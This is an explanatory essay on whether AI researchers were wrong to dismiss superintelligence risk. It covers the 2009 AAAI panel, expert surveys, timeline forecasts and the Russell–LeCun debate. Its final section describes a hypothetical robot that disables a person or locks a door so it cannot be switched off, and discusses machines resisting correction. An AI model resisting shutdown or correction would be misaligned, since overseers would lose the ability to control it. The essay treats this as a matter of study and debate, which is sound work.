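# Was mainstream AI academia wrong to dismiss superintelligence and existential risk?

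## What the field dismissed, and what "wrong" could mean

Artificial intelligence became an academic discipline in the 1950s, and for most of the time since, its researchers gave little thought to the possibility that machines might surpass human beings and escape their control. A handful of philosophers, mathematicians and futurists, many of them outside computer science departments, came to see that possibility as one of the gravest dangers humanity faces. The two groups argued in public mainly between 2009 and 2016, when many prominent AI researchers rejected the worry, some with open impatience. People still disagree about whether those researchers were wrong to reject it, partly because they mean different things by "wrong".

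The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". As Burden et al. (2023) note in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on AI and human extinction, he deliberately left open how anyone would build it. Human-level AI is a lower bar: AI that can do most human work at least as well as people, though surveys define it in differing ways. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. (A war that killed millions, and from which the world then recovered, would not count.)

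The idea that connects these terms is the intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Another name for this process is recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for the upheaval it would bring.

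### Four complaints in one word

Someone who says that mainstream AI academia got this wrong may be thinking of any of the following.

- The timing claim: superintelligence is very far off or will never come. Sceptics assert this.
- The danger claim: a superintelligent machine would threaten humanity. Sceptics deny this.
- The priority claim: the risk deserves research and attention now, compared with other problems. Most sceptics deny this too.
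- The conduct of inquiry: whether the field examined the arguments and published its reasons, whatever the truth turns out to be.

It is easy to be wrong on one of these and right on another. A researcher could be badly mistaken about when superintelligence will arrive but right that it would be harmless. Superintelligence could be forty years away and still deserve attention today, if making it safe takes forty years. A field can also reach a true conclusion without having done any of the work needed to justify it.

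A false belief also differs from one that was unreasonable on the evidence of its day. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity* (1993). That forecast was false, but its failure tells us little about whether his argument about machines designing machines was good, because the argument did not depend on the date. Sceptics should be judged the same way. If human-level AI came in 2035, it would refute a researcher who said in 2009 that it would never come, but not one who gave it a one-in-ten chance by 2040, since events with those odds sometimes happen.

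### Ignored for decades, rejected later

Several of the field's founders took these ideas seriously, contrary to the usual complaint that the field dismissed them for decades. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such warnings up to 1993. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may act too fast for anyone to step in, so its makers must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". I. J. Good famously said that the ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

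A magazine article by Darrach (1970) reported that Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, doubted whether man's limited mind could control "such immense mentalities". The article was popular journalism, and Minsky disputed its accuracy. But he gave a similar warning himself in his 1984 epilogue to Vinge's novel *True Names*, writing that a slight accident of careless design in machines that powerful could put their goals ahead of ours.

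Very little research followed. Muehlhauser, who ran an institute devoted to the problem, compiled a timeline that has thirteen entries for 130 years, though he called it incomplete. Three are for work by Good, and four others lead with a play or a piece of fiction. In 1970 Good hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and the safeguards. He proposed an association for the purpose, but nobody founded one in time.

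The timing claim does not fully explain this neglect in the early period. Several of the AI researchers whom Darrach consulted in 1970 thought Minsky's timetable was somewhat wishful, but their own estimate was about fifteen years. If the article is even roughly reliable, people who expected superhuman machines within their own careers did almost nothing about safety either.

Some mainstream researchers did work on the safety of less powerful systems. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, then at the University of Washington, published *The First Law of Robotics: A Call to Arms*. The paper deals with software agents that carry out chores on a computer. An agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent may succeed by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. Weld and Etzioni gave the agent's planning program two new kinds of instruction. One forbids it to disturb a given condition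 while pursuing its goal, and the other requires it to restore the condition afterwards. This is a small, tractable version of Wiener's worry about purposes. The paper does not discuss superintelligence, and Etzioni later became one of the best-known sceptics on that subject.

The field may not have had much to dismiss before 2000. Burden et al., who are sympathetic to the worry, describe most of the thinking from that period as "extremely speculative", and they call the scepticism of the astronomer Martin Rees perfectly reasonable for its time. Rees, who is well known for worrying about human extinction, had placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the visionary fringe. When Wiener complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines, he was describing the attitude of the general public.

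Until the 2000s, AI researchers typically said nothing about superintelligence or existential risk, so the premise that they dismissed these ideas needs amending. Scientists have to choose how to spend their time, and they can defend ignoring an idea by pointing to the many other speculative ideas that also went unexamined. If they reject an idea, people may fairly ask for their reasons.

### The AAAI panel

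The field's first prominent collective verdict came in 2009 from the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society of AI researchers, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel had twenty-five participants, according to *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), IJCAI's notice for a session at that summer's main international AI conference.

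The members were about as mainstream as any in the field. They included Barbara Grosz, Thomas Dietterich, Peter Stone, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni were also members, some years before they became famous for playing down the danger.

AAAI explicitly asked a panel to consider the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence, and to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control. The panel's terms of reference cite Good and Vinge. David McAllester chaired a subgroup on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, Milind Tambe chaired one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz chaired one on ethical and legal challenges. After months of email and telephone calls, members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at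 Asilomar on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows nineteen people, including Ng but not Etzioni.

In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report of a few pages. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They wrote that McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The subgroup also wanted to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges.

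Critics who quote that passage often leave out the text just before it. There, the panelists felt that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence, because they thought technical work would show how likely these were and what risks they carried. Much of this is a fair outline of an AI safety research programme.

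The two halves are in tension. If nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to study it, it is unclear how the panel knew that the likelihood was low. The panel could have answered that extraordinary claims start with a low probability, and that a vague one gives no reason to raise it. That is a reasonable position on the burden of proof, but Horvitz and Selman did not set it out. They also gave no probabilities or dates, although one subgroup had started with "timing" in its title.

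They came closest to giving a reason when they explained why 2009 was unlike 1975. The biologists had faced sudden, fast-moving developments, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its practitioners found somewhat disappointing. This was reasonable evidence for the timing claim in 2009, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligent machine would do once it existed.

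The panel also applied a different standard to malicious software. Members worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns and reasons. As far as Horvitz and Selman knew, no one had yet done so, but the panel still recommended proactive research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Yet it was comfortable about loss of control, which had not happened either. Perhaps the panel had a good reason for the difference, since smarter malware was much closer to existing technology than superintelligence was, but again the reason would have been worth a paragraph.

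Horvitz's remarks to the press did not rebut Good's argument. "Technologists are replacing religion," he told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), and he likened their ideas to the Rapture, as Rees had already done. These remarks concern the psychology of believers rather than Good's reasoning. The newspaper also reported that the scientists discounted the idea of intelligence springing spontaneously from the internet, but that idea is not part of Good's argument.

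### The missing rationale

The New York Times expected a report later in 2009, but in August Horvitz and Selman wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the final version had "not yet been issued". Three years later a scholarly volume on the singularity reprinted the piece with that sentence unchanged. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel still offered only the chairs' report and conference slides, and Horvitz's page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, listed no final report. It is safe to conclude that the panel never published one. A later AAAI presidential panel of twenty-four researchers did publish a full report, covering seventeen topics, in March 2025, according to Robohub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

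The promised rationale never appeared separately either. When a reader wrote to ask McAllester whether anyone had made progress in sharing it, he replied that many people had supported the wording. He added that, in his own view, nobody should rule out an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades, and that he was doing all he could to bring one about.

McAllester had chaired the subgroup that dealt with control, so his dissent matters more than another member's would. In July 2009 he told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who wrote up the conversation in *The Singularity* (2009), that machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. By "chain reaction" he meant a computer repeatedly bootstrapping itself into a better version, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Readers of the interim report would learn that the panel was sceptical "overall",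 but not that the subgroup's chairman thought the event was certain.

Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, criticised the panel's scepticism in a comment published alongside the 2012 reprint. He attributed it to disappointment that the long-awaited breakthrough had not come, which had led researchers to narrow their idea of what AI was. He thought a breakthrough might come in the not so distant future, named "deep machine learning" as a promising approach, and warned that dismissal might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, in a much milder comment alongside the same reprint, noted points of agreement and remarked that talk of the singularity is only partly about avoiding disaster.

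### Horvitz's defence

Horvitz had a better answer to the charge of complacency than the interim report suggests. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that many of the panel's questions were not easy to address in a single setting, so he had persuaded Stanford University to host a permanent study, AI100, that would report every five years. Under one of his eighteen sample topics, "Loss of control of AI systems", he asked whether superintelligences that act against human wishes are possible, how they might arise, and what research would help. Another topic, the specification and verification of safe behaviour in autonomous systems, carries forward the panel's most useful recommendation.

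In interviews he was less settled than the word "comfort" implies. When a radio reporter asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, he had mixed feelings. In the same broadcast he compared a virtual receptionist turning into something that takes over the world to a kite evolving into a 747 on its own. In January 2015 he told the BBC that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI, because researchers would be proactive about how they used it.

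This refutes the accusation that Horvitz ignored the problem. He did more than almost anyone else in the establishment to get it onto an agenda. His defence is weaker on the conduct of inquiry, because in his 2014 memo he asked for the reasons that the panel said it already had in 2009. The memo's framing is also slanted. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and he also wondered whether premature fear might slow or shut down valuable research. Both are sensible things to say about public opinion, but they treat the worry partly as a public-relations problem for the field, and the people judging whether it was warranted had an interest in the answer.

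The standing committee of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asked its first study panel to look at life in a typical North American city in 2030, and the panel chose eight domains, from transportation to entertainment. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", which was defensible over a fifteen-year horizon. But the panelists also wrote in their overview that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". The claim that such robots probably aren't possible applies to any date, and the panelists gave no argument for it in the overview. Nine members of the study panel or standing committee had earlier served on the AAAI panel, including Horvitz and Etzioni.

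### Chalmers and the argument in premises

Philosophers had been arguing about machine minds for decades, but usually not about superintelligence. Hubert Dreyfus doubted that computers could match human skill, and John Searle held that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Even if Searle is right, that would not refute Good's argument, which requires only that a machine be able to design better machines, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

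David Chalmers took on Good's argument itself in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He remarked that academics had paid the idea surprisingly little attention, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. Then he broke it into steps. Let AI stand for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

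1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are things such as a catastrophe, a loss of interest or a deliberate decision to prevent that step.

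For premise 1, he argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. He also argued that because evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, deliberate design should be able to do so too. Some computer scientists reject this premise. After reporting McAllester's views, Fortnow said he disagreed because "We are more than Turing machines", and his readers asked in what way. Horvitz and Selman reported no such objection from the panel.

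Premise 2 depends on the method people use to create AI. If the method is extendible, meaning that more of the same yields a better result, then whoever builds AI can soon build AI+. Chalmers accepted that some methods are not extendible. Ordinary reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but doing more of it does not create anything smarter. He thought programming and machine learning were probably extendible.

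For premise 3, the explosion, Chalmers had to assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. For example, if every generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off a little over a fifth above where it began. Chalmers discussed diminishing returns as a possible obstacle and did not claim to have ruled them out.

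A sceptical AI researcher could have made a real contribution here by working out how quickly returns diminish when a program improves a program. The panelists who asked for work on "different classes of such accelerating intelligences" had the right question, and they knew far more about the relevant systems than Chalmers did. An answer might well have supported the panel's scepticism.

Chalmers thought the bottleneck was software, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. Many members of the panel would probably have agreed. But Chalmers had laid out his argument in premises, so anyone who disagreed could say which one was false and why. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* printed a long series of replies that tried to do this.

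## The argument that superintelligence was too far away to matter

Chalmers's first premise allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive. A sceptical AI researcher could accept that timetable and still see no reason to act, because something so distant did not seem worth worrying about yet. Many of the best-known dismissals of the 2010s rest on this argument. In premises, it runs:

1. Superintelligence is many decades or centuries away, or will never come.
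2. Nobody can do useful work now on a problem that far away.
3. So worrying about it now is a mistake.

The argument was that superintelligence was a low priority because it was far away. This does not settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous, so a person could accept the whole argument and still expect superintelligence to kill everybody when it arrives.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The most famous version comes from Andrew Ng, who had led Google Brain, co-founded the online education company Coursera and sat on the AAAI panel. By 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub listed on 27 February 2015, a journalist asked him about the fear that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng replied that he did not try to stop AI turning evil for the same reason he did not "work on combating overpopulation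 on the planet Mars".

Andrew Ng said that overpopulation on Mars could be a serious problem in a few hundred years, with people dying of pollution, but that it was not productive to work on it now. He said AI might also turn evil in hundreds of years, or "maybe thousands of years from now—I don't know".

Ng also had a technical reason, which people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that humans learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He was right that humans learn differently, but machine translation then improved enormously with methods that still need far more text than a person does. The difference was therefore weaker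 evidence than it seemed that human-level AI was far away.

Ng had good instincts about other timelines. When Garling asked him about self-driving cars in May 2015 (*Why ‘Deep Learning’ Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*), he expected slow, incremental progress over perhaps twenty years. He explained that machine learning is good at getting a system from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy, but that reaching 99.99 per cent is hard. His forecast has proved much more accurate than most of what the car industry was promising at the time.

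Ng made a stronger claim with the Mars line on some occasions than on others. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he told a conference in March 2016 that he did not object to other people starting committees on killer robots, but did not want to be on one. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a written answer to a reader's question, Ng complained that the fear was already leading policy makers to misallocate resources to "a phantom". This complaint needs much more support than his modest remark about committees, because it concerns how everyone else should spend their time, not just how he spends his.

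Ng has since changed his timeline but not his conclusion. In February 2026 he put artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction within a century were about one in 10 million, and that in September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science". If human-level AI is only decades away, he cannot justify such low odds by saying it is too distant. He must now be relying on the claim that such machines would be harmless or easy to control, which the Mars analogy does not support.

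### Walsh and Brooks

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, made a more careful case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which disputed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that faster hardware alone does not produce more intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Being good at a task also differs from being good at getting better at it. Returns to self-improvement may diminish, and some computational problems get harder so quickly that even exponentially better machines would make little progress on them.

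The AAAI panel could have published this kind of reply in 2009. It directly addresses Chalmers's assumption that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. But Walsh showed only that returns could diminish, and did not measure how fast they do. He also allowed that people might still build superhuman machines through their own hard work. So even if he is right about everything, his arguments imply a slower, more gradual arrival and don't establish when it would happen.

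Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, criticized AI forecasters in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He argued that when a program labels a photograph correctly, people usually err in assuming that it knows a good deal about the things in the photograph, as a person would. He added that they extend exponential curves past the point where growth stops, and forget how long it takes to deploy anything in the physical world.

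On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, and he has graded himself on them every New Year since. Few people on either side have done this. He predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, a claim that may prove wrong but can be checked.

### What eighty Fellows expected

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted data rather than anecdotes. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long records of significant work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

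| Answer | Share | Fellows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Closed in March 2026, without superintelligence |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | Open until March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | Open |
| Never | 25% | 20 | Open |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5 per cent of the Fellows as agreeing with him.

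Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who later wrote a book about controlling advanced AI, was one of the Fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years". He was very worried, and he objected to being counted in this group. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence was a threat. With the same data, they said, he could have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Most people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

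This settles the question of the headline. The 75 per cent is also a bit high, since "more than 25 years" is the natural answer for someone who has no idea. In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that claims about risk should rest on data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements, but he did not defend the inference that superintelligence is no threat because it is far away.

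Etzioni was mainly arguing against an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 170 people for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, defining it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom also asked about consequences, and Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the leading researchers who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance to an outcome that was bad on balance or catastrophic. "Bad on balance" includes many outcomes short of extinction.

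Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, counted only 29 leading experts among the 170 respondents, drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who devote their careers to building it tend to think it can be built soon. This group also had a higher response rate, 64 per cent against 31 per cent overall.

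The objection is fair, but correcting for it changes the dates less than one might expect. Müller and Bostrom reported the 29 separately, and that group's median date for even odds was 2050 instead of 2040. In early 2017, Walsh ran a larger survey of 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences and 101 roboticists. The AI authors put even odds at 2061, the roboticists at 2065, and readers of a news website at 2039.

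Walsh concluded that society may have more time than the public fears. But he had also asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10 per cent, and the AI authors' median answer was 2035. So although Walsh was a sceptic and had deliberately avoided surveying enthusiasts, his survey produced a one-in-ten chance of human-level AI within eighteen years, far sooner than "hundreds of years".

### An illustration: research time against arrival date

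Whether a distant problem deserves work now depends on how long the work takes. Suppose, for illustration, that making human-level AI safe needs 25 years of research. We can treat the median answers of Walsh's AI authors as a single forecast, with a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, 50 per cent by 2061 and 90 per cent by 2109, and draw straight lines between those points.

| Plan | Research finished | Chance that human-level AI comes first |
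|---|---|---|
| Start in 2017 | 2042 | 21% |
| Wait until 2037 | 2062 | 51% |
| Start in 2017, but work before 2037 is only a fifth as useful | 2058 | 45% |

Under these assumptions, the loss from waiting twenty years is 30 percentage points if early work is fully useful and about 5 if it is mostly wasted. The forecast is the same in every row, so two people could agree about timing and still disagree about whether to start.

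Sceptics have a serious point when they say that research on unknown systems may be wasted. The safeguards in Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper worked inside a planning program that kept an explicit list of the conditions it was trying to bring about. Today's language models have no such list, so almost none of the technical work carried over. The paper's description of the problem is still relevant, since people still worry about agents that wreck something on the way to finishing a task.

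But some work is useful only if it is done early. Several routes to human-level AI may be open at once, and some may be much easier to make safe than others. A contributor to the discussion of *Response to Oren Etzioni* observed that finding out which routes are safer does little good once everybody has committed to one. I made up the figure of a fifth, but nobody in 2016 had a better one, including the people who were confident that it was zero.

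### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute devoted to the dangers of superintelligence, questioned whether experts can tell how far away it is. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Dafoe and Russell had used the similar case of Ernest Rutherford, who called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

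Yudkowsky thought researchers who say "decades" are mostly reporting how hard the problem feels with the tools they have. He once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one said that no program would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret.

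Yudkowsky also argued that waiting for a clear signal would not help, because there won't be one. He compared such a signal to a fire alarm, which makes it socially acceptable to leave a room, often after people have already noticed the smoke. In a classic psychology experiment, most people who were alone in a room filling with smoke reported it, but few did when two others sat there calmly. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were like the people in the second situation, each reassured by the others' calm.

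His examples from history are weak evidence because he picked them, and people rarely write about the experts who said "fifty years" and were right. AI in particular also has a long record of predictions that came too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. If experts err by decades in both directions, it is sensible to spread probability over a wide range of dates. That counts as much against certainty that superintelligence would not arrive for centuries as against certainty that it was near.

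### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni disagreed that human-level AI would arrive without warning. In February 2020 he proposed a set of "canaries in the coal mines", developments that would show it was approaching. Until they appeared, he wrote, Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars was entirely right. His proposal improved on "far away" because anyone can check whether these developments have happened. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints the article in full, with a critic's replies.

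The canary for conversation is dead. Etzioni pointed out that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could not work out what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy too large for a suitcase, and said that a substantive dialogue on a rich topic would count as a warning. ChatGPT could manage one by the end of 2022. The trophy sentence is a Winograd schema, and some programs had already passed 90 per cent on a standard set of those in 2019, before his article came out. (The panellist who had answered Yudkowsky was right about his two years, but not by much.)

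Self-driving cars are harder to judge. Etzioni's standard was human-level driving, including in situations as odd as a wheelchair user crossing the road. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only within set areas, whereas a human driver can go anywhere. As for AI doctors, a chatbot can take a patient's history and discuss a diagnosis fluently, but no AI yet does a doctor's whole job.

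Etzioni's remaining canary was a machine that frames its own learning problems, choosing what to learn and collecting the data. In 2020 he thought this was far off. AI agents now write training code, pick datasets and run machine-learning experiments. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that AI is speeding up research and that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year. Etzioni set no threshold for this canary, so people can reasonably disagree about whether AI already frames its own learning problems or is only close to doing so.

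Etzioni's argument also required "ample time" between the first canary's collapse and human-level AI, enough to design off-switches and agree on red lines. He did not estimate how long that gap would last or how long the work would take. The critic replied that this would be a poor time to start, because by Etzioni's own account human-level AI would be close once the canaries began to collapse. If the forecasters with the shortest timelines are right, superintelligence will arrive about five years after the first canary collapses, while the research in the illustration above took 25 years.

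Etzioni also compared preparing for a very unlikely catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason to believe in God. The comparison works only if the chance is tiny. Walsh's respondents gave human-level AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2035, and people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than that.

### Who underestimated progress

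Nothing in December 2026 meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. All eighty of Etzioni's Fellows were therefore right to reject the ten-year answer, and the 54 who chose "more than 25 years" may also prove right. This does not count against Bostrom, because Dafoe and Russell quote him as saying that the medians in his own survey put too little weight on late dates.

More recent forecasts have been poor, and most have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

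Todd, a writer who was more bullish than most, also guessed too low. In August 2025 or soon after, he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September of that year. AI researchers were furthest off. In December 2024, more than a thousand of them were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

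People who had published at the top conferences seem to have been wrong by nearly three decades on a forecast less than two years old. This strongly supports Yudkowsky's view that experts cannot sense how far away an advance is. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence itself, because a machine can check its answers in mathematics but not when driving a taxi through a snowstorm. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

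His scorecard covers forecasts from 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show that the Fellows of 2016 were unreasonable on the evidence they had. It does undermine confident claims that 25 years was the limit of the foreseeable future. If superintelligence arrives before March 2041, 74 of the 80 will have been wrong about the date, and most of the time available for preparing will have passed while the field was still comparing the problem to overpopulation on Mars.

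## The arguments that it would not be dangerous or deserve priority

Several well-known sceptics thought that superintelligence would be harmless whenever it came, or that its makers would easily keep it under control. Others objected mainly to the attention the risk was getting, because AI was already hurting people in ordinary ways.

### Fetching the coffee

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) bases the case for danger on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it looks for the best way to achieve it. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a sufficiently capable machine may destroy what was left out. The machine will also resist correction, because it cannot achieve its objective if someone switches it off.

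Russell's usual example is a robot that fetches coffee. He turned it into a small mathematical model during a 2019 argument on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. The robot earns a reward only for delivering the coffee. A person nearby has a small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot maximizes its expected reward by pressing the button, which requires no malice, consciousness or survival instinct.

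Suppose, for illustration, that the coffee is worth 1 point and the person has a 1 per cent chance of intervening. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. If the designers subtract half a point for pressing the button, the robot does better by leaving the person alone. Sceptics have this kind of safeguard in mind, and it works in this example.

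The penalty on the button fails if the task is worth 100 points, because the robot then expects 99 points if it leaves the person alone and 99.5 if it presses the button. It also fails if the robot can lock the kitchen door to keep the person from reaching the switch, because the designers penalized only the button.

We can use the model to work out what a perfect optimiser would do with a crude objective, but not whether engineers will build perfect optimisers or give them crude objectives. The better objections are about those two questions.

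### Drives and safeguards

Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist, thinks that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then running AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued similarly in *Scientific American* that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that clever machines will naturally want power, as people often do. But Russell's robot has no such drive and disables the person only in order to deliver the coffee.

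When Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun about Russell's point, LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. He said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody is stupid enough to do. Designers would also keep a way to add more safeguards later, he said. If all that failed, he argued, a second machine built solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

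The point about finished tasks is a sound reason to give machines tasks that end, but it does not help with an objective like making as much money as possible on the stock market, which a machine never finishes. The guardian machine also needs a correct objective, so the problem of specifying one remains.

Zador argued that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because people fight back, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about that could just put a force field around its off-switch. Russell was not reassured, since a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador is probably right about weak machines, but if a machine behaves well only because misbehaving is risky, its good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong.

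LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell used this to argue that Facebook's engineers were not stupid and had still put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the story unremarkable, because the company had seen bad effects and corrected them.

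I think Russell and LeCun were both right about Facebook. Able people do install bad objectives, and they can fix them if the system doesn't resist. The crux is whether a far more capable system would resist. LeCun expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio wondered whether LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem while Russell was not.

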